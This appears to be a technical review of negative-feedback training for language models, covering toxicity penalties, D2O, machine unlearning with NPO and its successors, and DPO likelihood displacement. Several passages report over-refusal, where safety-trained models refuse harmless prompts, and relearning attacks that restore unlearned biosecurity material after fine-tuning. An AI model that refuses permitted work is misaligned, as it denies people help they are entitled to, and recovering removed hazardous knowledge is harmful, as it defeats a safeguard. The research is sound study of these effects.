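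They compared TNT with the two older penalties on a 220-million-parameter model that replied to online comments. The older penalties also included likelihood training on all acceptable tokens. The table shows the results after each method cut toxic replies by at least 75%. Its last two columns count obvious language errors.

| | Toxic replies | Replies identical to the original model's | Repeated words | Stray "??" |
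|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.2% | 100% | 16 | 4 |
| Minimising log p | 1.8% | 2.1% | 287 | 136 |
| Unlikelihood | 1.7% | 20.4% | 23 | 1,122 |
| TNT with forward KL | 1.9% | 40.1% | 33 | 3 |

TNT preserved far more of the original behaviour but still fell well short of its target. It changed 60% of replies. The researchers always took the most likely token when generating replies, so a model that matched the target exactly would have changed only the roughly 8% of replies that contained a flagged token.

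TNT did less well at reducing unsupported claims in news summaries. The only version that Zhang and colleagues list at a 75% reduction in these claims left 7.3% of summaries unchanged, slightly fewer than the 8.2% for unlikelihood, but it produced far fewer stray question marks (67 compared with 324). On a larger model, with a billion parameters, TNT struggled to remove more than half of the unsupported claims.

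The target has two limits. First, it removes tokens position by position, a shortcut that Kim and colleagues criticised using the example of the word "malaria", because openings that tend to lead to a bad word remain as common as before. Second, rescaling makes any harmful word that no one flagged slightly more likely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest flagging such words in later rounds. In the earlier example with ten phrasings of the same harmful advice, the plain penalty instead made the nine phrasings it did not target less likely.

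### Harmful replies set against the model's own

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, wanted to discard the preferred replies in safety datasets because many of them are also harmful. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the human-labelled dataset they used, both replies are unsafe in 47% of pairs. Their method, Distributional Dispreference Optimization (D2O), keeps only the replies that people labelled harmful and contrasts each with K replies from the model. In the form they tested, the loss for one prompt is

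−log σ( (β/K) Σ log[p(yᵢ)/p₀(yᵢ)] − α log[p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)] )

Here y⁻ is the harmful reply, the yᵢ are the model's own replies, p₀ is the original model, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training makes the harmful reply less likely and the model's own replies more likely on average, and the updates shrink as the gap between them grows. Because the model's own replies are averaged, one bad reply among the K has limited influence. The researchers set K to 11 and both α and β to 0.1, and trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, on about 14,000 prompts.

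Two reward models scored the replies for harmfulness and helpfulness. D2O lowered Alpaca's harmfulness from 1.36 to −4.27, but also lowered its helpfulness from −11.86 to −13.17. DPO trained on the full dataset used many more human labels but only reached a harmfulness of −3.16. Both reward models came from the same SafeRLHF data, so they may favour a model trained on it. However, two human annotators who rated replies to 200 prompts also judged D2O the most harmless.

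D2O needs no human-labelled good replies, but it does use positive training. To obtain the model's own replies, Duan and colleagues added one of eleven instructions to each prompt, such as a request to avoid dangerous, illegal or racist content. They then left the instruction out during training, so the model learned to give its more careful replies without being told to be careful. Their comparisons show how much each part contributed:

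| Training signal | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 1.36 | −11.86 |
| Harmful replies, lowered | −0.91 | −13.49 |
| Careful replies, raised | −1.44 | −13.53 |
| Both, but without the instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 |
| Both (D2O) | −4.27 | −13.17 |

Training on harmful replies alone is the closest thing here to purely negative safety training. It used a bounded loss, known in work on unlearning as negative preference optimization, which measures how far the probability of harmful replies falls relative to the original model. This alone reduced harmfulness by 2.27, compared with 2.80 for the careful replies alone and 5.63 for both together. It also reduced helpfulness slightly more than D2O did.

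Without the instructions, almost all the benefit disappeared, and the result was worse than using none of the model's own replies. Alpaca's ordinary replies to these prompts were often harmful, and the loss made them more likely. Contrasting bad replies with a model's own output only helps if that output is better.

Duan and colleagues argue that people identify bad replies more reliably than good ones, but their own check only weakly supports this. An automatic classifier flagged 47% of the replies that people labelled unsafe, compared with 41% of the whole dataset, so either the labels or the classifier must be quite noisy.

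### Penalising meaning as well as words

The methods so far penalise particular tokens, although harmful advice can use many different words. Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2024), in *Semantic Loss Guided Data Efficient Supervised Fine Tuning for Safe Responses*, tried to penalise similar meanings too. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for tokens with similar meanings. If e(v) is the embedding of token v, scaled to length one, and y is the next token of a harmful reply, their loss is

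−‖e(y) − Σ p(v) e(v)‖²

Training moves the average embedding of the model's predictions away from the embedding of the harmful token. If that token is "poison", moving probability from "kill" to "talk" lowers the loss, even when "poison" is already too rare for unlikelihood training to have much effect. The loss doesn't measure whether a token far from the harmful one makes a sensible reply, so this method also needs ordinary data. Lu and colleagues trained on up to 1,000 harmful replies mixed with 20,000 ordinary instruction-following examples.

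They compared this loss with a plain unlikelihood-type penalty and with Safety-Tuned Llamas, an earlier method that trains on safe replies to the same kind of prompt. The table gives the total number of harmful replies they counted across four benchmarks, which together contain 518 toxic prompts.

| Safety examples in training | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, plain penalty | 0 | 13 | 12 | 55 |
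| Llama 7B, distance in meaning | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Llama 7B, safe replies | 14 | 27 | 50 | 80 |
| Llama 13B, plain penalty | 2 | 2 | 1 | 74 |
| Llama 13B, distance in meaning | 3 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Llama 13B, safe replies | 5 | 9 | 16 | 75 |

The plain penalty needed more safety data than the distance loss, as Lu and colleagues conclude, but how much more depended on the model. On the 13B model, it did as well as the distance loss with 300 examples and failed only with 100. They attribute the difference to the meaning captured by the embeddings. But the two losses also differ in how quickly their effect on the model fades during training, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit comes from the embeddings.

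Penalising harmful replies also worked at least as well as imitating safe ones at every size in the table, though the two methods almost tied on the 13B model at 100 examples. Ordinary answers got hardly any worse. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of instruction-following, Llama 7B's answers beat a fixed older model's 54.5% of the time after the plain penalty, 57.4% after the distance loss and 56.1% after ordinary training alone.

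### Refusals and other replacements

A low count of harmful replies doesn't show what the model says instead. CRINGE's chatbot often gave sympathetic small talk. It answered one obscene message by saying it was sorry the user felt that way and asking about pets. Duan and colleagues report that D2O's model refused unethical requests with explanations and friendly suggestions, while the model trained with DPO tended to be brief. The D2O model's friendliness may come from the instructions used to collect its replies, one of which asked for the tone of a caring friend or therapist.

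A model that refuses dangerous requests can also refuse harmless ones. Lu and colleagues measured this over-refusal with XSTest, a benchmark that includes 250 harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill (stop) a Python process. They expected their models to refuse such prompts less often than models trained on safe replies, because their models' training data contained no refusals.

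Under both penalties, the models refused harmless prompts more often as they became safer. On a plot of over-refusal against safety, they fell along the same curve as the models trained on safe replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that refusals in the training data do not cause over-refusal. But the result shows only that a model can come to over-refuse without them. Models trained on refusals may still over-refuse partly because of those examples.

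Negative gradients may explain the refusals. When training penalises a harmful answer, replies that were already likely become more likely. These may include refusals, since the model has seen many in the large amounts of human writing it was trained on. If the penalty also spreads through the shared weights to prompts with similar words, some ordinary answers to a harmless question containing "kill" would become less likely too. The experiment did not test this explanation directly.

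Lu and colleagues suspected that their models were reacting to individual words, so they added 3,335 harmless prompts containing words from the toxic ones, with helpful answers written by another model, Mixtral. Adding these examples made Llama 7B less safe under both penalties. When they increased the weight of the penalty to compensate, the model began answering in languages other than English. They blame the machine-written answers for this decline in language ability. But the foreign-language answers appeared as they strengthened the penalty, and switching languages also makes the penalised English words less probable.

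## Making a model forget by lowering the probability of chosen texts

Nearly all of the chat experiments combined the penalty with training on ordinary conversation or better replies. Research on machine unlearning offers a cleaner test, because its simplest method has no positive signal. Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain texts, such as private records or copyrighted books. Researchers call these texts the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Training a new model on the retain set alone would achieve this exactly, but it costs too much for a large model. Researchers therefore adjust the existing model and, when the experiment is small enough, compare the result with a retrained one.

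The simplest method, gradient ascent, raises the prediction loss −log p(y) on every text y in the forget set. This is the plain penalty from the dog example, applied to a fixed collection of texts. But the model should end up behaving as if it had never been trained on those texts, which is a stricter goal than making them rare. A model never trained on text about an author will sometimes guess the author's birthplace correctly, so lowering the probability of the right answer almost to zero overshoots the goal.

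### Why gradient ascent collapses

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran gradient ascent by itself. (They are a different group from the one that developed Targeted Negative Training.) The model's general performance quickly fell to zero. On the forget set, the model briefly came closer to the retrained model, then moved away and began to produce gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse.

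One explanation for the damage to a model's other text is that a plain penalty keeps pushing hard against texts the model has already forgotten. Each step lowers a rare token's logit by almost the full step size, however rare the token has become. The loss has no minimum, so training keeps changing the weights at full speed after the model has forgotten the chosen texts, and the model uses those same weights to produce all other text.

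Zhang and colleagues prove that under gradient ascent, a logistic regression model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps when the inputs to be forgotten have little in common. Logistic regression is a simple model with two possible labels.

A developer could stop training before the collapse. When the task was to forget 1% of the data, gradient ascent did best at its sixth step and then got much worse. But the best step to stop at varied between tasks, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict it.

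### A push that weakens as the text is forgotten

Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), is the DPO loss with the preferred reply left out. Let r be the text's current probability divided by its probability under the reference model. The loss for one text is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Unlike log p, this cannot fall below zero. To find how hard it pushes on log p, write r^β as exp(β(log p − log p₀)), where p₀ is the reference probability. Its derivative with respect to log p is βr^β, so the derivative of the whole loss is

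(2/β) × βr^β/(1 + r^β) = 2r^β/(1 + r^β)

This is the weight that NPO puts on the gradient, where gradient ascent always has a weight of 1.

| r | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start of training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/100 | 0.020 | 0.77 | 0.98 | 1 |
| e⁻⁵⁰ | almost 0 | 0.013 | 0.76 | 1 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because a 100-token text reaches e⁻⁵⁰ when its tokens keep, on average, 61% of their original probability. For a single token, β = 0.1 hardly slows training. The five plain penalties in the dog example lowered the probability of *poison* from 0.01 to about two in a million, and at that level the weight is still 0.60.

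As β approaches zero, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. For small β, r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, so the loss is approximately

(2/β) log 2 + log r

The first term is a constant, and log r equals log p minus the fixed number log p₀, so only log p is left to minimise, as in gradient ascent. The weight correspondingly approaches 2/(1 + 1) = 1.

At larger values of β, the difference between NPO and gradient ascent adds up over a long run. Suppose each step of gradient ascent lowers a text's log-probability by 1, so that 1,000 steps lower it by 1,000. With β = 0.1, 1,000 steps of NPO lower it by about 53, and the next 1,000 lower it by only about 7 more. NPO therefore keeps moving the model away from its starting point, but more and more slowly. Zhang and colleagues prove this logarithmic growth for logistic regression.

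The weight also changes the size of the push on each text but not its direction, so the squeezing effect remains. Unlikelihood training barely affects a text that was rare from the start, while NPO pushes every text at full strength at first and then weakens the push according to how far the text's probability has fallen.

### Runs with and without retained text

Zhang and colleagues first tried a small artificial problem, in which a classifier with 128 adjustable weights had to forget 200 examples and retain 1,000. Gradient ascent closely matched the retrained model on the forgotten examples but drifted further and further from it on the retained ones. This happened even when training included the retained examples, and even though gradient ascent's learning rate was a tenth of NPO's. NPO with retained examples drifted slowly and then levelled off. Among the methods that never used retained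 examples, NPO gave a better trade-off than gradient ascent.

They then used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers about each. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on all the authors and tried to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. For each question, they calculated the ratio of the probability of wrong answers to that of a correct one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for whether these ratios differ between the unlearned and retrained models. They counted any value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. This standard is lenient because it requires only that the test detect no clear difference. A second score, model utility, combines nine measures of how well the model answers questions about retained authors, real authors and the world in general.

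Gradient ascent on the forget set alone never reached a forget quality of 0.05 when the model had to forget 10 or 20 authors. NPO exceeded 0.05 for 2 and 10 authors. For 20 authors, only NPO combined with training on retained text achieved both meaningful forgetting and good utility.

Every success beyond that point also relied on retained text. NPO with retained text was the only method to pass for 40 and 60 authors. For 100 authors, its forget quality was only about 0.001 until the researchers gave the retained text five times the weight of the penalty, and for 180 authors they used twelve times. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases, though they measured forgetting only on questions from the original 20-author task. The paper's most striking result, forgetting 90% of the data, therefore comes from training with a large positive component.

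Besides protecting other knowledge, retained text improved forgetting on the 20-author task. Forget quality rose as the weight on retained text increased from 0 to 2, then fell between 2 and 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that retained text preserves the form of an answer while the penalty removes the facts. This would bring the model closer to a retrained one, which answers fluently but wrongly. Models trained with NPO and retained text did give wrong answers in the usual sentence patterns, while gradient ascent often produced repeated words or nonsense.

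These comparisons show each method at the epoch (one pass through the training data) where its forget quality was highest, so they leave out any later decline. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) followed NPO without retained text for ten epochs on the 10-author task, and the model's utility fell from 0.76 to 0.11.

They also ran both methods on MUSE, a benchmark with much larger forget sets, made up of news articles or the Harry Potter books. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 100.

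| | News, forgotten | News, retained | Books, forgotten | Books, retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 69.4 |
| Retrained model | 31.7 | 55.3 | 30.1 | 69.0 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| NPO alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with retained text | 21.2 | 5.9 | 0 | 3.7 |
| NPO with retained text | 45.0 | 42.4 | 0 | 10.6 |

Used alone, both penalties removed knowledge the model was meant to keep along with what it was meant to forget. Adding retained text to NPO preserved much of that knowledge on News, but the model then kept more of the material it was meant to forget than the retrained model had. On Books, NPO lost most of the knowledge it was meant to keep even with retained text. The case for negative feedback alone therefore depends on using small forget sets and stopping training in time.

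### Replacing the logarithm

*RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also gives the penalty a lower limit, but uses a different method from NPO. It trains models on their own answers to mathematics problems, rewarding each correct answer and penalising each wrong one. If w is the strength of the penalty, the obvious loss for a wrong answer is w log p, which has no lower limit. *RIFT* replaces it with w × p, which stays between 0 and w.

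The paper attributes the instability of the first version to its derivative with respect to p, w/p, which grows without bound as p approaches zero. But training changes p through the logits. The derivative of p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), so the derivative with respect to that logit is w(1 − p), which never exceeds w. The push on the logit therefore stays bounded but, as in gradient ascent, does not fade as p approaches zero.

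With the replacement, the push on log p is w × p, so it shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. Here p is the probability of the whole answer, which is tiny for any long text. Applied literally, the formula would hardly penalise a long wrong solution, unless the training code works token by token or corrects for length.

RIFT's results are good but do not isolate the effect of the penalty. Liu and colleagues compared RIFT with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on correct answers. The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after training on problems from the MATH dataset.

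| | Original model | Correct answers only | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 22.5% | 25.6% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 29.0% | 45.8% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5% | 42.4% | 44.3% |

RIFT's learning rate was one fifth of the other method's, which may account for some of the difference. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 0.5 or 0.8 made little difference to the smallest model, whose average accuracies were 37.5%, 36.8% and 37.2%, respectively. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but the results would look the same if the penalty had almost no effect. RIFT also rewards correct answers, and in the main runs the reward was five times as strong as the penalty, so it does not test negative feedback alone.

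### Penalising only the words that matter

Zhou and colleagues suspected that NPO damages models because it penalises every word of a text. In a sentence about where an author was born, for example, the model only needs to forget the name of the city. The researchers used two methods to separate the words to forget from general ones. In one, they asked ChatGPT. In the other, they hid each word in turn from DistilBERT, a small language model that fills in blanks, and treated the word as general if DistilBERT guessed it.

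Restricting NPO to the unwanted words helped less than the researchers had hoped, because utility on the 10-author TOFU task still fell by 74%. The general words also became less likely, even though they were exempt from the penalty, so carefully marking the unwanted words does not contain the damage. The dialogue models that He and Glass studied had also lost common words, but their training had penalised those words directly.

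Their remedy, Targeted Preference Optimization (TPO), has two parts. The first is ordinary training on the general words, which is positive feedback but needs no text from outside the forget set. The second is a penalty on the unwanted word's logit instead of its probability. A penalty on probability can be satisfied by raising the logits of other words, as happens to *talk* in the dog example. Lowering only the logit of *poison*, by 1, takes its probability from 0.01 to 0.0037. The other three probabilities rise to about 0.604, 0.302 and 0.091 and keep their original ratios, as exact removal would require. This calculation assumes that training changes the logits directly. In a model with shared weights, the penalty may still disturb the other words. Lowering every logit by the same amount would also satisfy the penalty, without changing any probability.

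On TOFU, TPO kept 70% of the model's utility when forgetting 20 authors, with better forget quality than the other methods. On MUSE, it scored zero on retained knowledge for both News and Books until the researchers added retained text, which raised the scores to 43.7 for News and 40.2 for Books. So when the forget set was large, TPO still needed retained data, even though it spared the harmless words in the forget set.

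### How NPO compares with later methods

Researchers still use NPO as a standard baseline, generally with retained text. *TULIP* (2026) describes NPO this way, and *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) runs it with β = 0.1 and equal weights on forgetting and retention. Current rankings are therefore weak evidence of how the penalty performs by itself.

SimNPO, one of its successors, removes the reference model. In *Simplicity Prevails*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out that r equals 1 for every text at the start of training, however well the model knows it. NPO therefore starts by giving every text equal weight, and may train too hard on texts that need little change. SimNPO instead uses the text's own probability, adjusted for length. Zhou and colleagues found that on Books with retained text, SimNPO kept 52.7 of the original 69.4 points of retained knowledge, while NPO kept 10.6.

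Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) also ranked SimNPO first among eight methods in *OpenUnlearning*, but they warn that their ranking procedure has limitations. The order varies in later tests. In *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026), over five runs on the 5% TOFU task with Llama 3.1 8B, NPO had an average forget quality of 0.79 and utility of 0.63, compared with 0.75 and 0.65 for SimNPO. The gap in forget quality is small relative to the variation between runs, since SimNPO's scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.99.

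Newer methods do considerably better on at least one measure. *BLADE* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.7 to judge answers after models were trained to forget 1% of TOFU, and combined forgetting and retention into a score with a maximum of 1. Gradient ascent scored 0.59, NPO 0.64 and SimNPO 0.22, while the paper's new method, also called BLADE, scored 0.97. NPO matched it on retained answers but left far more of the targeted material in place. A method's inventors may tune it more carefully than its rivals, but the gap is large. The simple penalties also leaked material they were meant to remove, and not because they were too gentle on the rest of the model.

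### Whether forgotten material comes back

A low probability after unlearning could mean that the knowledge is gone or only that the model no longer expresses it. Researchers often test this by training the model further. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that both gradient ascent and NPO models recover quickly when trained on the forget set. That recovery is weak evidence that the knowledge had remained, because the new training could have taught the material again. Dorna and colleagues therefore compared unlearned models with a control model that had never seen the forget set, and many of the unlearned models learned the material faster.

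Training on unrelated text is a stronger test, because it cannot teach the missing facts. *BLUR* (2025) describes models that had unlearned biosecurity material from PubMed articles and regained some of it after fine-tuning on harmless general-purpose data. In its own tests, all the harmless data brought back some of the forgotten material, and text that overlapped more with that material brought back more. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds recovery after training on harmless data that contains none of the target texts, and attributes the recovery to syntax.

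*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on well-known facts that appeared in neither the forget set nor the retain set. After this fine-tuning, a model unlearned with NPO and a technique meant to prevent relearning still answered 58% of the forgotten questions correctly in the worst case. The fine-tuning was deliberately strong, with no attempt to keep the model useful, so milder training might restore less.

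Retraining does not always restore forgotten material, however. The same paper also tested its own method, JensUn, by retraining the model on two of the five forgotten topics. On questions about the other three, the model answered 3 of 60 correctly after 200 steps and 9 of 60 after 1,000. By contrast, *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests by Deeb and Roger that also retrained the model on one part of the forget set and measured recovery on another. In those tests, leading unlearning methods had recovery rates above 88%.

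Relearning results depend on the format of the new training data. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) compared a model that had unlearned multiple-choice questions through NPO with one that had unlearned full documents through another method. Relearning tended to need fewer examples when the new data matched the format of the unlearning data, even when both formats contained the same information. A model that relearns slowly from data in one format may therefore relearn quickly from data in another.

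## Preference training that lowers the good answer along with the bad one

In the unlearning experiments, a penalty did less damage when training also raised the probability of some good text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. Every update combines a penalty on the rejected answer with an equally weighted reward for the preferred one, yet the preferred answer often becomes less likely.

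### A loss that depends only on the gap

DPO starts from the formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty, p*(y) = p₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β log Z

DPO puts the model in training, p, in place of p*. Subtracting the reward of the rejected answer y⁻ from that of the preferred answer y⁺ cancels Z and leaves the margin:

m = β log(p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺)) − β log(p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻))

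If people choose y⁺ with probability σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + exp(−m)), then the best fit to their recorded choices is the model with the lowest value of

−log σ(m)

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis, derives the gradient. Each step moves the model's weights in the direction

β(1 − σ(m)) × [∇log p(y⁺) − ∇log p(y⁻)]

The push up and the push down have the same weight, which shrinks as the margin grows.

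The loss depends on the probabilities of the two answers only through their ratio. Suppose β is 0.1, and training makes the preferred answer 10 times less likely and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.49, just as it would if the preferred answer had become 100 times more likely and the rejected one had not changed. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this fall in the preferred answer's probability "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

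### The squeezing account

Ren and Sutherland proposed that the good answer loses probability because training pushes down the rejected one. They analysed a simplified model in which the network turns each prompt into a fixed list of numbers, its features, and training changes only the final layer, which converts features into logits. In this model, penalising an answer sends probability to the most likely other answer. This is the squeezing effect from the four-continuation example. It is stronger when the distribution is concentrated on a few answers or when the rejected answer was already rare. DPO usually trains on a fixed dataset, so it can keep penalising answers that have become rare.

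Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets (Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback). They tracked the probability of 14 kinds of answer to 500 of the training prompts. Under ordinary fine-tuning on preferred answers, rewordings of those answers first became more likely and later less likely, while scrambled sentences became less likely throughout. Under DPO, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely after prolonged training.

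Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, measured how DPO changed output probabilities on Pythia-410M with Anthropic-HH. DPO lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.90 on average, which makes them about 150,000 times less likely, and lowered that of rejected answers by 26.35. The log-probability of the model's own most likely output rose by 5.85, as the squeezing account predicts.

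### The objection from fixed features

Razin and colleagues point out that squeezing cannot lower the preferred answer in the setting where Ren and Sutherland analysed it. When each answer is a single token, the −p(v) term that the reward's gradient contains for each token v cancels the +p(v) term in the penalty's. The preferred logit then rises by some amount c, the rejected logit falls by c, and no other logit moves. The log-probability of the preferred answer therefore changes at the rate

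c × (1 − p(y⁺) + p(y⁻))

which is never negative. In the four-continuation example, pairing the penalty on *poison* with an equal reward for *complain* would leave the ratio of *talk* to *move* unchanged.

Real models behave differently even in this simplest case. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models to answer in one word whether they would say a given statement. They then ran DPO on a single prompt with one pair of one-word answers. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over the runs in which the loss fell steadily.

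| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred answer | Gaining words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

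When the two answers had opposite meanings, the lost probability went to other spellings of the preferred word, such as "yes" with a space in front, which is harmless. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that meant something else. Tajwar and colleagues had suggested that limited model capacity or multiple training examples cause the preferred answer's probability to fall, but here it fell in an eight-billion-parameter model trained on one example.

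The harmful shift was sometimes brief. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer *No* over *Never*, the probability of *Yes* had risen by 0.40 on average after five steps. By step 25, the model mostly gave the rewarded answer in a different spelling, a lower-case "no" with a space in front, whose probability had risen by 0.90. A developer who stopped at step five would have had a model that often said the opposite of what the training rewarded.

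### How the opposite answer gains

If the features were fixed, the preferred answer's probability could not fall in these one-word runs, so changes in the features must be part of the cause. Razin and colleagues call the features the hidden embedding, h. The model also stores a vector for each token, called its unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of h and that vector. DPO changes both h and the unembeddings. It moves h in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's, which raises the logit of every token whose unembedding points the same way.

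For example, suppose each unembedding has two numbers, the first of which measures agreement. Let *No* be (−1, 1), *Never* (−2, 1) and *Yes* (2, 1). Subtracting *Never* from *No* gives (1, 0), which points towards agreement because *No* is less negative than *Never*. Moving h one unit in that direction changes the logits of *No*, *Never* and *Yes* by −1, −2 and +2. If the model started with probabilities of 0.90 on *No* and 0.05 on each of the others, it now has about 0.47 on *No*, 0.01 on *Never* and 0.52 on *Yes*. The logit gap between *No* and *Never* has widened, which lowers the loss, but the most likely answer is now *Yes*, the opposite of the preferred answer.

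The example leaves out the simultaneous change to the unembeddings, which raises the probability of *No*. The preferred token falls only if the effect shown in the example outweighs that increase. In the real models, the difference between the two unembeddings had a larger component at right angles to the preferred token's vector than along it, so tokens unrelated to the preferred one could gain a lot of probability.

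### Ren's reply and longer answers

Ren accepts that the push up on the preferred answer and the push down on the rejected one cancel in a single step on single tokens, but argues that they stop cancelling once the answers diverge. If the preferred answer begins "I think" and the rejected one "I don't believe", the model predicts "think" and "don't" from the same text, but every later token from different texts. The penalty on each later token then squeezes probability with no matching reward at the same position.

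Ren tested this on a tiny model with fixed features and 16 tokens, where each token depends only on the previous one. Rewarding random sequences made the model's distributions flatter. Rewarding some random sequences and penalising an equal amount of others made them more concentrated. Squeezing therefore still happens when penalties are paired with rewards and answers are longer than one token. But the test measured the shape of the distributions, which can become more concentrated without the rewarded sequences becoming less likely.

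Razin and colleagues' formula for longer answers supports part of this reply. It contains inner products between the hidden embeddings at each position of the two answers. These terms come from updating the unembeddings, so they would remain if the hidden embeddings were fixed. Because the model uses the same unembeddings at every position, a penalty at one position of the rejected answer also changes the prediction at any position of the preferred answer that has a similar hidden embedding. A longer preferred answer can therefore become less likely even with fixed hidden embeddings, whereas a one-word answer can do so only if they change. For longer answers, both mechanisms may contribute. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the simpler model with fixed hidden embeddings, on the grounds that several effects seen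 in this model also appear when language models are fine-tuned.

### The CHES score

Razin and colleagues turned their formula into a score for choosing training pairs, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If H⁺ is the sum of the hidden embeddings at all positions of the preferred answer and H⁻ the same sum for the rejected one, then

CHES = H⁺ · H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖²

The score is positive when the component of H⁻ along H⁺ is longer than H⁺. Higher scores should mean a larger fall in the preferred answer's probability. The full formula multiplies each inner product by a coefficient that depends on the model's predictions. CHES sets every coefficient to one, which is a rough approximation because only about 69% of the coefficients were positive on average.

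To test the score, the researchers used it to rank preference pairs from UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, took 512 pairs around each of five points in the ranking, and ran DPO on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, ranking the groups by score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by how much the probability of their preferred answers changed. Training on high-scoring groups sharply lowered that probability, while training on low-scoring groups raised it. The drop was not predicted by either of two other measures, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other and the similarity of their last hidden embeddings.

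Part of the score's success may come from length. Nearly all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products with one another, so a longer rejected answer makes H⁻ larger and raises the score. Razin and colleagues noticed that high-scoring pairs often had a longer rejected answer, but they did not include length among the measures they compared with the score. For the refusal experiment, they divided the score's first term by the product of the two answers' lengths and the second by the square of the preferred answer's length.

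### Training to refuse that produced fewer refusals

The refusal experiment used two chat models that already had some safety training, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of 450 unsafe requests. The researchers kept 435 of them and used 85% of those for training. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a separate judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it was the preferred answer. If both had the same label, a reward model chose between them. The researchers then ran DPO for one pass through the data, with β at 0.1.

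| | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These figures are for the training prompts, and refusals fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The usual trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop, because the training was meant only to make the models refuse. The preferred answers became less likely, and both models started complying with some requests for which they had originally written two refusals.

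In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals, so most of the penalties fell on refusals. As with *No* and *Never*, the update raises whatever distinguishes the preferred refusal from the rejected one, which may have nothing to do with refusing.

The researchers also trained on each kind of matched pair separately, and refusals dropped both times. When both answers in a pair were refusals, training always rewarded a refusal, so the drop must come from displacement. Rewarding compliance can explain the drop without displacement when both answers complied.

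The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, or about 18 pairs for each model. Training on these raised the refusal rate instead of lowering it. Training on much less data could explain a smaller drop, but not a rise. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made the refusal rate fall again.

The filter mainly discarded pairs in which both answers refused or both complied, since these tended to score highest. A developer might get much of the same benefit without calculating any score by keeping only pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer. A further run, which paired refusals with compliant answers as labelled by humans, suggests that this would work. The preferred answers became more likely, and the refusal rate did not collapse. But the answers in this run also came from a varied set of different models,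 and training used a lower learning rate, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

### When the fall is harmless

Many developers have used DPO to improve chat models, and Razin and colleagues infer that displacement is often harmless in ordinary instruction-following. A request for advice usually has many acceptable answers, so a model that was already good will probably shift the probability lost by the preferred answer to another acceptable one. In mathematics, almost any displacement does harm because few answers are correct.

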